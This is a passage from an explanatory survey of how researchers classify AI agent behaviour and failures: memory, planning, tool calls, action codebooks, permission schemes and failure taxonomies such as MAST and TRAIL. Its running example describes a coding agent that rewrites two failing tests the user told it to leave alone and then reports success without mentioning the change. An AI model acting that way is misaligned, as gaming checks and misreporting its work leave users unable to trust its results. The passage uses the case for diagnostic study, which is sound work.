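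Choosing among plans requires several candidates and a way to pick one. Agentless, one of the agents Rombaut studied, first locates the relevant code, then generates 20 candidate patches by default and takes a majority vote. Tree searches also evaluate partial attempts and can abandon a weak branch early. More candidates help only if they don't all share the same mistake. If the agent in the example run had written 20 patches after step 2, all of them might have changed the module named in the note, and the vote would have chosen a wrong edit. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) classifies this kind of planning under decomposition, as a tree instead of a single chain.

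An external planner is a separate program that searches for a sequence of actions. In LLM+P, the language model translates the task into a formal planning language, a conventional solver finds the plan, and the model translates it back. The solver can respect complicated constraints that a language model might break, but somebody has to state the goal exactly. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (2024) argues that flexible, personal goals are very hard to translate this way, and uses a trained neural network as the external planner instead. Even the short request in the example run would be hard to translate, since the user doesn't say whether "26" means 1926 or 2026.

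Revision depends on feedback, which Wang and colleagues divide into three sources. It can be an error message from the environment, an objection from a person, or a critique of the agent's work from a model. The agent receives environmental feedback at step 4, ignores it at step 5 and uses it at step 6.

Huang and colleagues measured how much revision helped in a small experiment with an early OpenAI model. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct succeeded in 57% of cases and cost $152. Reflexion, which adds a written reflection on the failed attempt and one retry, succeeded in 71% and cost $220. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Reflexion raised the success rate from 34% to 39% and the cost from $66 to $112. Huang and colleagues credit reflection, but Reflexion also got a second attempt that ReAct did not. A fairer comparison would let ReAct retry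 without reflecting. Current models are much stronger, so the size of the gain is probably different for them.

These distinctions let a reviewer ask whether the agent had a plan, whether it considered an alternative and whether it revised its plan in response to evidence. At step 3, for example, the reviewer can see that the plan never included checking whether the module contained the parser.

The boundary between planning and reasoning is poorly defined. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) divides planning into forming a plan and reflecting on it, and treats reasoning as central to both. Wang and colleagues classify chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a form of planning. CoALA classifies writing such steps as reasoning, and defines planning as the stage in which the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to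 choose an action. Huang and colleagues classify the thoughts in ReAct as reasoning and its actions as planning.

Gao and colleagues found a more practical division when they examined how researchers describe agents. Researchers mostly used "reasoning" to mean working on information the agent already had, and mostly used "planning" to mean deciding what to do next. Gao and colleagues also separate deciding, or committing to an action, from executing it. If the agent writes at step 2, "The note says the parser is in this module, so I will edit it," the first half is reasoning and the second is planning or perhaps deciding. A single label for the sentence leaves out part of it, and two annotators may well choose different labels.

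### Memory

Researchers have proposed more rival classifications for memory than for any other component. Hu and colleagues classify it by three criteria, including form and function. Form is where the information is stored. Token-level memory consists of separate items, such as text notes, that somebody can inspect and change. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights, and latent memory is stored in its internal states while it runs. Function is what the information is for: providing facts, improving later work through experience, or supporting the current task. The outdated note is a token-level, factual memory.

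Their third question, dynamics, describes how memory changes, and they express it with three operators:

- formation: M′ₜ₊₁ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)
- evolution: Mₜ₊₁ = E(M′ₜ₊₁)
- retrieval: mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

Here M is the whole memory and φ is what the agent has just produced or received, such as a tool result or a partial plan. Formation selects what may be worth keeping. Evolution merges the new items with the old, resolves conflicts and discards what is no longer useful. Retrieval takes the memory, the agent's current observation o and the task Q, and returns the items m that the model will receive.

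This helps diagnose the failure more than the label "memory" does. If the note was correct when the agent wrote it, formation worked. Retrieval also worked, since the note was about the date parser. The failure was in evolution, because the note still had the old location after the parser had moved.

Other surveys classify memory differently. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) adds a fourth form, external workspace memory, for files, databases, logs and stored skills. It notes that the forms differ in how easily people can edit and audit them, in privacy and in the resources retrieval requires. For example, a developer can correct one line in a notes file more easily than an error stored in the model's weights. The fourth form overlaps with token-level memory, though. The note in the example run is workspace memory while it is in the file and token-level memory once the harness has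 copied it into the prompt.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies memory by substrate, mechanism and subject. It criticises the division into forms, functions and dynamics for concentrating on the agent's tasks and neglecting how to design memory for users. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) lists these schemes alongside another that divides memory into implicit, explicit and agentic. The schemes have little in common beyond addressing where information is stored.

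How an agent selects memories can matter more than what they are. Wang and colleagues summarise the usual method as a score for each memory m, given a query q:

score(m) = α · recency(q, m) + β · relevance(q, m) + γ · importance(m)

The agent retrieves the memory with the highest score. Wang and colleagues report that many systems set α and γ to zero and so consider only relevance. Suppose the outdated note scores 0.9 for relevance, 0.1 for recency and 0.5 for importance, and a newer note about the parser's move scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. A system that considers only relevance retrieves the old note, which scores 0.9 to the newer note's 0.7. With all three weights at 1, it retrieves the newer note, which scores 2.1 to the old note's 1.5. If nobody wrote the newer note, the system retrieves the old one whatever the weights are.

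Discarding memories has received less attention. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues described changing and deleting memories as understudied. The systems Wang and colleagues surveyed use fairly crude rules. One overwrites its oldest entries when the store is full, another deletes entries when a user tells it to, and a third uses a model to merge action sequences into a single plan once it has collected five for the same sub-goal.

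*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to CoALA, which separates facts from experiences but gives both the same rules for updating, ownership and decay. The paper argues that a fact should last until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting habit. This counts against fixing the example run by making old notes expire. A module's location is a fact, and a time limit would remove old notes that are still true along with the false one. It would be better to replace the note when the parser moves, but the memory system would first have to be told about the move.

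Early surveys classified memory by how long it lasts, dividing it into short-term and long-term stores. Hu and colleagues argue that these need not be separate parts, because one store can serve both purposes depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. Meng and others still separate a context manager from a state store, which makes sense in software because the context manager controls what the model sees now and the state store controls what the harness keeps.

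Longer contexts blur this distinction further. Mini-SWE-agent keeps its entire history in the prompt, so its context serves as its memory within a run. Other harnesses summarise old messages when the context fills up. Hu and colleagues describe this rolling summary as both a way to manage limited space and a temporary memory of events. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model keeping all its long-term memory in a very long context. For an annotator, the most workable test for memory may be whether the information would survive the end of the run. The outdated note would survive, but the error message at step 4 would not unless the harness saved it.

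Retrieval from documents is also hard to separate from agent memory. In classic retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches passages from a fixed collection and puts them in the prompt, whereas an agent's memory builds up from its own actions. Hu and colleagues concede that this distinction has become less clear, since some retrieval systems now update what they store and both research communities claim the same systems.

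### The stages of a tool call

Memory and planning affect the outside world only through actions, which for most agents are tool calls. A call can go wrong at any of five stages: the agent decides to call a tool, chooses one, and fills in the arguments, then the harness executes the call, and the agent reads the result. At step 4 of the example run, the agent was right to run the tests and chose the correct tool, but gave it a path that doesn't exist. The call was still executed properly, because it returned an error, which is the correct response to a bad path.

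In most agents, the model decides whether to call a tool, and GovTech includes this decision in the tool-use capability. In others, the harness decides. Agentless, for example, calls the model at fixed points in a sequence of scripts, so if it failed to run a test when it should have, an investigator would look for the cause in the scripts.

The choice of tool depends on what is available, and that can change during a run. Six of Rombaut's 13 agents fix their tools at the start. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilds the list for every request to the model, and Prometheus offers different tools at different points in its workflow. To judge whether an agent chose badly, an annotator needs the list as it stood at that moment, which a trace of calls and results may not include. (How tools differ in their effects and in the permission they need is a separate classification, of actions.)

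When an agent has very few tools, choosing a tool is hard to separate from filling in its arguments. Mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, a command line, which it uses to read, search, edit and run tests. Moatless Tools has 37 kinds of action. If both tried to run the wrong test program, the error might be a wrong tool in Moatless Tools but would be a wrong argument in mini-SWE-agent. Counts of "wrong tool" and "wrong argument" are therefore not comparable across harnesses. Rombaut ran into the same problem when counting tools, and also recorded what the tools do. The agents look much more alike on that measure, since every agent that lets the model choose its own tools can read, search, edit and execute.

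Filling in arguments usually means producing text that software can parse. In CoALA's terms, the harness turns the model's output into an action name and arguments, stores both in working memory and uses them to run the action. In AutoCodeRover, the search agent describes the calls it wants in ordinary language, and a second model call converts the description into a structured request, with up to five retries. A bad file path could then come from either step, and the annotator would have to compare the description with the request to tell which.

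A sound tool request can still fail if the outside service is down or a safety control refuses the call. Codex CLI has a separate model score the risk of each call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80. Someone who reads only the agent's side of the trace might mistake such a refusal for a broken tool.

The last stage, reading the result, is easy to overlook because the trace often shows the result followed directly by the next action. Rombaut describes an extreme case in one version of Agentless, where the model calls an editing tool and is always told that the file was edited successfully, whatever it asked for. The tool call serves only to get the edits in a structured form, and scripts apply them afterwards. The fixed reply is enough for that design, but a model that asked to replace text that isn't in the file would have no way of finding out.

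Step 5 belongs either to this last stage or to the first stage of a new call. The agent may have misread the error, or understood it and decided to try again anyway. Or the model may never have seen the message because the harness had cut or summarised it. The prompt that the harness sent at step 5 would show whether the model saw the message. The first two explanations are hard to tell apart unless the agent wrote down its reasoning.

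### A failure between components

Even with memory, planning and tools divided this finely, checking each part in turn may not reveal the fault, because every part can work correctly while the agent still fails. Steps 2 and 3 show how this can happen. Suppose that a developer moved the parser to another module last month, after the agent wrote its note, and that the agent has received no update since. The memory returns the most relevant note it has, the plan to find the parser and edit it is sensible, and the editing tool changes exactly the file it receives. Even with a better search and a better editor, the agent would retrieve the same note and change the wrong file. The mistake occurs as information passes from one part to another, when the model treats the old location recorded in the note as the parser's current location.

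Labelling this a "memory" failure is a judgement about which component should have done the checking. A memory could reasonably be required to keep its contents true, but a planner could just as reasonably be required to check a location before acting on it, or an editing tool to show the model what a file is for before changing it. Meeting any one of these requirements would have prevented step 3, and the list of components gives no reason to prefer one.

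Failures of this kind also appear in real traces. Rombaut cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel of three agents whose written thoughts sometimes didn't match the actions that followed. The mismatch affected only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps but correlated strongly with failure. The thought may be sensible and the action valid, so checking either one alone could miss the problem. The correlation doesn't prove that the mismatches caused the failures, since harder tasks might produce more of both. Cemri and colleagues describe a similar case between two agents in a multi-agent run, where one agent never sent the username format to its supervisor.

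Component lists are better at supporting experiments. *Beyond the Model* builds a small harness from separable modules so that researchers can vary one at a time, and attributes the gains mainly to structured tool use and better-regulated exploration. *Harness Engineering* reports an experiment in which Lin and others let a program improve a harness automatically, then tested the harness's parts. Tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and the tools) accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. Such results help a team decide which components to work on, but they are averages over many tasks, and a component that helps on average may still have misled the agent in a particular run.

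To diagnose single runs, a component list must also record what each component passes on and what the receiving component relies on without checking. Some harnesses already make these handovers visible. Prometheus divides its work among nested workflows, and the code at each handover names the fields passed, such as the title, body and comments of a bug report, so a developer can see if something is missing. Most agents pass information as plain text in the prompt, so the annotator has to reconstruct the handover. For step 3, the annotator might record that the memory passed the model a module name without a date, and that the model used it without opening the module to check.

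## Actions: describing what an agent does during a run

An annotator needs words for what the agent did, such as "read a note" and "edited a file", before recording that it trusted the note without opening the module. These words are neutral, since the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Coding agents are supposed to edit files, and step 3 of the example run went wrong only because the agent edited the wrong one. Repeating a failed call was pointless at step 5, but it would have been sensible if a brief network fault had caused the first failure.

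A list of failures leaves out the runs in which the same behaviour did no harm, which makes it hard to tell how closely the behaviour is linked to failure. In one failed run that Gao and colleagues examined, SWE-agent, a coding agent that repairs problems reported on GitHub, wrote that it should test its change, noted that it could not run the server it needed, and submitted the change anyway. They then looked for this pattern in 32 SWE-agent runs and found it in four of the 16 that failed and one of the 16 that succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance.

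### The ten actions of Act·onomy

Gao and colleagues' codebook, Act·onomy, describes behaviour at three levels: 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories, which are the most specific labels. The actions are:

| Action | What the agent does | Sub-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | exchanges information with users, other agents, tools or its surroundings | 5 |
| Retrieval | obtains information for the task from documents, knowledge bases or the web | 5 |
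| Reasoning | produces new content from information already in its context | 9 |
| Planning | works out what to do next | 4 |
| Evaluating | judges quality or correctness against a known answer, stated requirements or its own standards | 3 |
| Deciding | commits to an option, or settles whether to act at all | 4 |
| Executing | carries out an action, including ending the run | 3 |
| Reflecting | examines its own errors, results or feedback | 3 |
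| Learning | changes its knowledge, procedures or model weights in ways that outlast the run | 5 |
| Memory | stores, reads, updates or discards information in an external memory, such as a to-do list | 5 |

A full label has one term from each level. If the agent in the example run had asked the user whether "26" meant 1926 or 2026, the label would be *grounding*, *interact with users*, *ask for clarification from people*.

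To build the codebook, Gao and colleagues used a language model to extract 780 sentences describing agent behaviour from 35 research papers. They set aside seven papers for testing and dropped eight as off topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. They started with six actions from CoALA, the framework based on cognitive science. The model then suggested a code for each sentence, and one of six researchers accepted, renamed or replaced the code, or discarded the sentence. The list grew to 13 actions, which the researchers merged into ten. No new actions appeared in the seven test papers. In a larger collection of 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, the top two levels of categories stayed fairly stable, but new leaf categories kept appearing.

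These tests show that the codebook suits the way researchers write about agents, which may differ from what agents do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may describe what an agent is designed to do ("the agent reflects") and omit small actions visible only in a trace. The codebook's structure suggests that this happened. Reasoning, which researchers describe often, has nine sub-actions, while executing, the most common action in SWE-agent's traces, has only three (carrying out a plan, debugging and terminating).

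Some boundaries are also unclear. The source papers often used "learning" and "reflecting" interchangeably, and Gao and colleagues kept both to preserve a subtle distinction. Learning also overlaps with memory, since the codebook uses the same phrase about refining memories to illustrate both updating a memory and learning from new experience. An agent that corrected its outdated note could therefore receive either label.

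### From a trace to a profile

A program applies the codebook to traces with the help of a language model. It works in six steps:

1. It splits the trace into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action.
2. It finds the passages in the thoughts and actions that indicate a behaviour.
3. It labels each passage at all three levels, or proposes a new sub-action or leaf if none fits.
4. For ambiguous passages, it consults a library of earlier cases with the labels and rules that people settled on.
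5. It counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase.
6. It combines the counts, summaries and quotations into a profile that a user can browse.

The failed SWE-agent run took 16 turns and received 53 labels. Its phases were searching, two dead ends, finding the right file, and a final phase of patching, recovering and submitting. A successful run on another problem took 10 turns and received 33 labels. Its phases were locating, patching, verifying and submitting. Each label comes with the words that prompted it, so a reader can check it without rereading the whole trace.

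Gao and colleagues used the program to compare 100 traces from each of three systems. AG2 is a framework for agents that work together by conversation, and its traces came from mathematical word problems. SWE-agent and the multi-agent system HyperAgent worked on software problems. Executing made up 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels, 20.3% of AG2's and 17.3% of HyperAgent's. HyperAgent's most common action was reasoning, at 24.0%, compared with 15.7% for SWE-agent. Evaluating made up 13.6% of AG2's labels, the largest share of the three systems, and reflecting made up only 0.8%.

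Sampling variation does not explain the differences between systems. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew separate sets of 25 traces and measured the distance between the sets' profiles, where 0 means identical. Two sets from the same system were typically 0.060 to 0.069 apart, while sets from different systems were 0.149 to 0.244 apart.

However, the profiles would be just as stable if the tasks caused the differences. AG2's traces included instructions to verify answers, which might explain why it evaluated so much. HyperAgent and SWE-agent did the same kind of work, but on different samples of problems. HyperAgent also solved none of the problems in its 100 traces, so its profile describes only failed runs. A researcher would have to give all three systems the same tasks to attribute a difference to the systems.

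The percentages are also shares of labelled passages, so they don't measure time or effort. If an agent writes longer explanations before each command, the program labels more passages as reasoning, and the share labelled as executing falls even if the agent runs the same number of commands.

Counts also discard the order of events. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) recovers some of that order by treating each trace as a sequence of Act·onomy's ten actions. It measures how often each action occurs, which actions occur in the same step, which follow one another, and whether they come early, midway or late in the run. These measures could show that an agent tends to evaluate its work only at the end. They would be less useful for judging step 7, because an agent that sees a test fail and then edits a file follows the same sequence whether it repairs the parser or rewrites the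 test.

### Classes based on commands and logs

A simpler approach is to classify the commands. Yang and others, in their original analysis of SWE-agent, grouped its frequent command sequences into five classes: reproducing the problem, locating the file, locating the line, editing and submitting. Annotators need to interpret less text to apply these classes, which match the stages of a programmer's work. Gao and colleagues point out that the classes omit how the agent plans, evaluates results and revises its approach between commands. The classes are also specific to repairing code and would be little use for an agent that books flights.

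Commands can be uninformative as well. A command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a date or deletes a folder, so the annotator has to read the script.

Logging standards are more general because they name the operations that software performs in any kind of task. The OpenTelemetry project sets common formats for the records programs keep of their own operation, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists names for creating an agent, invoking one, calling a model in several ways, retrieving documents and executing a tool. If an operation ends in an error, the record must include the type of error, such as a timeout. The record includes messages only if the developer chooses, since they may contain private data.

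The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, says that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by late August. The newer version adds operations for planning, running a workflow and using memory. Wang notes that these records do not expose a model's private reasoning and appear only where somebody has set up the software to produce them.

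The harness can write such records during the run, without an annotator who might choose the wrong label. They are good for finding slow or failing operations. But if the agent edits and tests through tools, steps 3 to 7 of the example run would all be labelled *execute tool*. Some harnesses might even record step 4 as successful because the test tool ran and returned a message, although the message reported an error.

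### Classes based on effects and permission

Someone deciding what an agent may do cares more about an operation's consequences than its name. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agents' tools. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (NIST, 2025) lists seven possible bases: what a tool does, what it can access, how much harm it could cause, how reliable it is, the form in which the agent uses it, how easily people can monitor it, and how much discretion the agent has in using it. The participants did not settle on one, and some suggested combining several because potential harm, for example, depends on where a tool is used as well as on the tool itself.

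NIST then worked out two of these schemes. One divides tools by purpose into perception, reasoning and action. A search engine is for perception, a calculator or a memory store is for reasoning, and a code interpreter or a robotic arm is for action.

The other scheme has two dimensions. The first is whether the agent can only read, can write within limits, or can write freely. The second is whether it works in a trusted or an untrusted environment. An agent that answers questions using a company's own documents only reads, and it works in a trusted environment. An agent that researches a topic on the open web also only reads, but in an untrusted environment, where a page might contain hidden instructions. An agent that operates a whole computer writes freely in an untrusted environment. The second dimension is useful because even reading may be harmful when an agent acts on what it reads.

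This scheme describes what a system can do. The agent in the example run would belong with coding agents that write freely in a trusted repository (where a project's code is stored), even if it had behaved perfectly.

An annotator has to classify individual tool calls to find out what agents do with such access. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for 998,481 calls made through the service that lets other companies' software use Claude. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent was acting without explicit human instructions. Among groups of similar calls, moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks of a system's health averaged 1.1 and 8.0. A single scale from "safe" to "risky" would not show that an agent can have a lot of freedom in harmless work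 and very little in dangerous work.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

These figures depend on what Claude could infer from one call and its context. Anthropic could not link calls into complete runs, so actions that were harmful only in combination would look harmless. It also could not tell whether some actions were real or part of a test. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound.

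Counting approvals alone can make attentive users seem careless. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were probably watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

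A harness can also control permissions automatically. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to allow or block actions that its lists of permitted commands and its isolated environments don't already cover. In testing, the classifier sometimes allowed a case on one attempt and blocked it on another, usually because a policy or prompt was too vague. Permission classes therefore need written boundary rules as much as failure modes do.

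### The example run under two schemes

The table labels the example run with Act·onomy's actions and sub-actions, and also by effect. It assumes that the project is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file.

| Step | Act·onomy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the work | planning: decomposes the task | none outside the agent |
| 2. Reads the outdated note | memory: reads memory | reads |
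| 3. Edits the wrong module | executing: carries out the plan | writes; reversible |
| 4. Calls the test tool with a bad path | grounding: uses external computation | none, since no test ran |
| 5. Repeats the call | grounding: uses external computation | none, since no test ran |
| 6. Corrects the path; two tests fail | reflecting: responds to an error; grounding: uses external computation | runs code; probably leaves no change |
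| 7. Rewrites the two tests | executing: debugs | writes; reversible |
| 8. Reports success | grounding: interacts with the user; executing: terminates | sends a message, which the agent can correct but not unsend |

Several of the Act·onomy labels are debatable. Both edits could be labelled grounding, since that action includes modifying digital objects, and the codebook has no leaf category for editing a source file.

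The labels also leave out what the tools returned, because the program labels only thoughts and actions. Steps 4 and 5 look like two ordinary attempts to run code, with no sign that the first had failed. At step 8, an honest report would receive the same labels as the misleading one.

The effect column shows that steps 4 and 5 changed nothing, which is useful to somebody looking for damage, but it also makes step 7 look mild. The user could restore the original tests in seconds, but would first have to know that the agent had changed them, and that wasn't in the report at step 8. Labelling a change "reversible" is therefore reassuring only if somebody is likely to notice it.

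Steps 3 and 7 have the same effect and the same top-level action, and a scheme based on commands would label both "edit a file". Recording which file the agent edited would separate them into *edits source code* and *edits a test file*. The second label does not by itself indicate a failure, since some tasks ask the agent to write new tests. Step 7 was wrong because this user had told the agent to leave the test files alone, so the annotator has to read the instruction as well as the action.

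## Failure modes found by reading traces

The categories in a failure taxonomy describe what an agent did wrong, unlike action labels, which only describe what it did. Researchers can define these categories in advance or derive them from traces of failed runs. The best-known taxonomy derived from traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues developed.

### Grounded theory

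Their method was grounded theory, which the sociologists Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967. The researcher begins without a hypothesis or a list of categories and works roughly as follows:

1. Choose cases that differ in ways likely to matter (theoretical sampling).
2. Read them and attach a short label to each event of interest, in words close to the event itself (open coding).
3. Compare each newly labelled passage with earlier ones, and split, merge or redefine the labels where necessary (constant comparison).
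4. Keep notes on why the labels changed and how they seem to be related (memoing).
5. Group the labels into broader categories and define them.
6. Stop when further cases add nothing new (theoretical saturation).

Suppose a reader labels step 5 of the example run "runs a failed command again". In another trace, an agent rewrites a function it had already finished, and the reader writes "redoes finished work". After comparing the two labels, the reader might merge them into "repeats a step". Merging makes counting easier but loses a difference that matters for repair, because a limit on identical calls would prevent the repeated command but not the rewritten function. The method includes the comparison, but whether to merge the labels depends on what the taxonomy is for.

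Cemri and colleagues had six experts read 150 traces from five systems working on programming and mathematics. The experts stopped when they found no new failure modes in further traces. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. The other three were HyperAgent, AG2 and an AppWorld system in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one everyday service, such as email or a music player.

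This saturation holds only for traces like those in the sample, and it depends on how closely people read. Each of the six experts spent a little over 20 hours on the 150 traces. If they divided the traces among themselves, they had about 48 minutes for each 15,000-line trace, or more than 300 lines a minute. If each expert read every trace, they had about eight minutes per trace. They must have skimmed much of the text, and could easily have missed a failure that appeared in only one line of a long tool result.

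Three experts then tested the draft list. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list by adding, merging or removing modes. The discussions took about ten hours. This process made the definitions clearer, but it is also likely to remove real failures that are hard to recognise.

Finally, OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished list of 14 failure modes to 1,642 traces from seven systems, using a prompt that contained the definitions and some labelled examples. The labels can show how often those modes occur, but this step was not designed to find new ones.

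### The 14 modes of MAST

MAST sorts its failure modes into three groups. The shares below come from the third version of the paper, and earlier versions give different percentages.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **about 44%** |
| Disobeys task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobeys role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
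| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out and the agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **about 32%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
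| Fails to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Ignores another agent's input | An agent disregards information or advice from another | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
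| **Task verification** | | **about 24%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all checks of the result | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check something important, but inadequately | 9.1% |

These shares add up to 100%, so they appear to divide up the failures that o1 labelled rather than give the proportion of runs that had each problem. A separate count of 400 of the traces confirms this, because it includes 327 instances of step repetition, while 15.7% of all 1,642 traces would be only 258.

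The shares also depend on which systems supplied the traces, because the systems fail in different ways. AG2 supplied 597 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus, a general-purpose system, supplied 30 each. AppWorld often stops too early, perhaps because it has no fixed workflow to show when the job is done, and OpenManus tends to repeat steps. Premature termination would probably rank higher in a collection with more AppWorld traces.

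A failure label doesn't mean that the run failed, either. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT and concluded that some modes are more "fatal" than others, because information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions appeared only in failed runs. But their percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 runs from each system, in which 22 runs succeeded and 38 failed in total. If that was the sample, unawareness of termination conditions appeared in four failed runs and information withholding in two, which is too few to call either mode fatal. The successful runs averaged about 1.0 failure labels each, only slightly fewer than the average of about 1.3 for failed runs.

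Some modes are hard to tell apart in a trace. If an agent lacks information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the harness may have dropped it from the conversation. MAST has a mode for each cause because they need different fixes. An annotator has to look back through the messages to choose one.

The group names are less precise than the definitions. Reasoning-action mismatch makes up about two-fifths of inter-agent misalignment, but an agent working alone can also say one thing and do another. Task derailment can also happen with only one agent. Someone who saw only the group totals could conclude that poor communication between agents caused about a third of the failures, when much of that third might have happened with a single agent.

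### TRAIL and AgentErrorTaxonomy

MAST says little about the ordinary software faults that stop an agent from working, such as a missing password or a service that is down. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, a study from the evaluation company Patronus AI, added categories for these. They support most of their categories with earlier research on what language models and software tools get wrong, so in Nickerson and colleagues' terms they started mainly from theory. The taxonomy has 20 kinds of error in three areas:

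| Area | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | language-only hallucination (an ungrounded statement); tool-related hallucination (an invented tool result or ability); poor information retrieval; tool output misinterpretation; incorrect problem identification; tool selection error; formatting error; instruction non-compliance |
| System execution | tool definition issue; environment setup error; rate limiting (the service refuses further calls for now); authentication error; service error; resource not found; resource exhaustion; timeout |
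| Planning and coordination | context handling failure; resource abuse (excessive tool calls); goal deviation; task orchestration error |

Four annotators with software engineering experience applied the categories to 148 traces. They read each trace span by span and recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact (low, medium or high). Annotating a trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and checking brought the total to nearly two hours. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace.

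Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. The experiment's design partly explains this share. The traces came from two agents, one answering questions that require web searches and one repairing software. Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. But the software runs produced less than a third of the errors, so the extra rules cannot explain the whole result.

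Frequent errors often had little impact. About 44% of errors in the group that includes formatting and non-compliance were low-impact. System execution errors were rare, but an agent can seldom recover from a failed service on its own. A team that fixed the most common category first could spend its time on badly formatted output while occasional service failures ended whole runs.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, sort errors by the part of the agent in which they occur. Their AgentErrorTaxonomy has five modules, with these main types of error:

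- memory: hallucination, retrieval failure and over-simplification, as when an agent forgets which places it has visited
- reflection: misjudging progress or misinterpreting the outcome of an action
- planning: inefficient plans and ignored constraints
- action: wrong format, wrong parameters, or an action misaligned with the plan
- system: step limits, tool failures and faults in the environment

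They labelled 200 failed runs with it. One hundred came from the household game ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. A later version of the paper, *AgentDebug*, keeps the five modules and uses them in a program that looks for the initial error that caused a failure.

The modules resemble the component lists used to classify agents, so they are convenient for a developer whose agent has those components. Reflection is a doubtful case because many agents have no separate module for it, and the same model call may both judge the last result and choose the next action. For such agents, "reflection" describes a kind of thinking that the annotator has to infer from the text.

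### The example run under the three taxonomies

The table codes the failures in the example run. MAST was designed for systems with several agents and the run has only one, but most of MAST's failure modes can still apply.

| Event | MAST | TRAIL | AgentErrorTaxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an outdated note (steps 2–3) | no close match; perhaps *fails to ask for clarification* | *tool output misinterpretation*, if reading memory counts as a tool call | memory, though none of its main types fits well |
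| Calls the test tool with a bad path (step 4) | none | *resource not found* | action: wrong parameter |
| Repeats the call (step 5) | *step repetition* | *resource abuse*, though one repeat is hardly excessive | reflection: misinterprets the outcome |
| Rewrites the tests (step 7) | *disobeys task specification*; *incorrect verification* | *instruction non-compliance* | planning: ignores a constraint |
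| Leaves the rewrite out of its report (step 8) | none; *information withholding* concerns other agents | none for the omission; perhaps *language-only hallucination* for the claim of success | reflection: misjudges progress, if the agent believed its report |

The taxonomies come closest to agreeing on step 7, where each has a category for ignoring a constraint. But MAST puts it under system design, TRAIL under reasoning and AgentErrorTaxonomy under planning. They also put step 5 in three different groups: system design, planning and coordination, and reflection. If two teams classified the same runs, one with MAST and the other with TRAIL, the first could report that most failures came from system design and the second that most came from reasoning.

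They differ more on the outdated note. AgentErrorTaxonomy points to memory, although a true record that has since become false is neither a hallucination nor exactly a retrieval failure. MAST's closest memory mode is the loss of conversation history, but this agent kept something it should have discarded. A report based on MAST would emphasise the repeated call and the poor verification. The team might then limit retries and lock the test files, but the next run would still start in the wrong module. A team that looked only at memory might correct the note, but its agent could still rewrite the tests the next time they failed for another reason.

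This gap probably comes from how each list was made. Grounded theory only yields failures that occur in the sample, and someone who applied it to agents that keep notes for months would almost certainly have noticed outdated notes. Zhu and colleagues' scheme includes memory errors whether or not they are common.

The two labels for step 4 differ in how far back they trace the failure. "Resource not found" describes the response to the call and is classed as a system execution error, which suggests that something outside the agent broke. "Wrong parameter" describes what the agent did to cause that response, and is more useful for this run because the test tool worked correctly.

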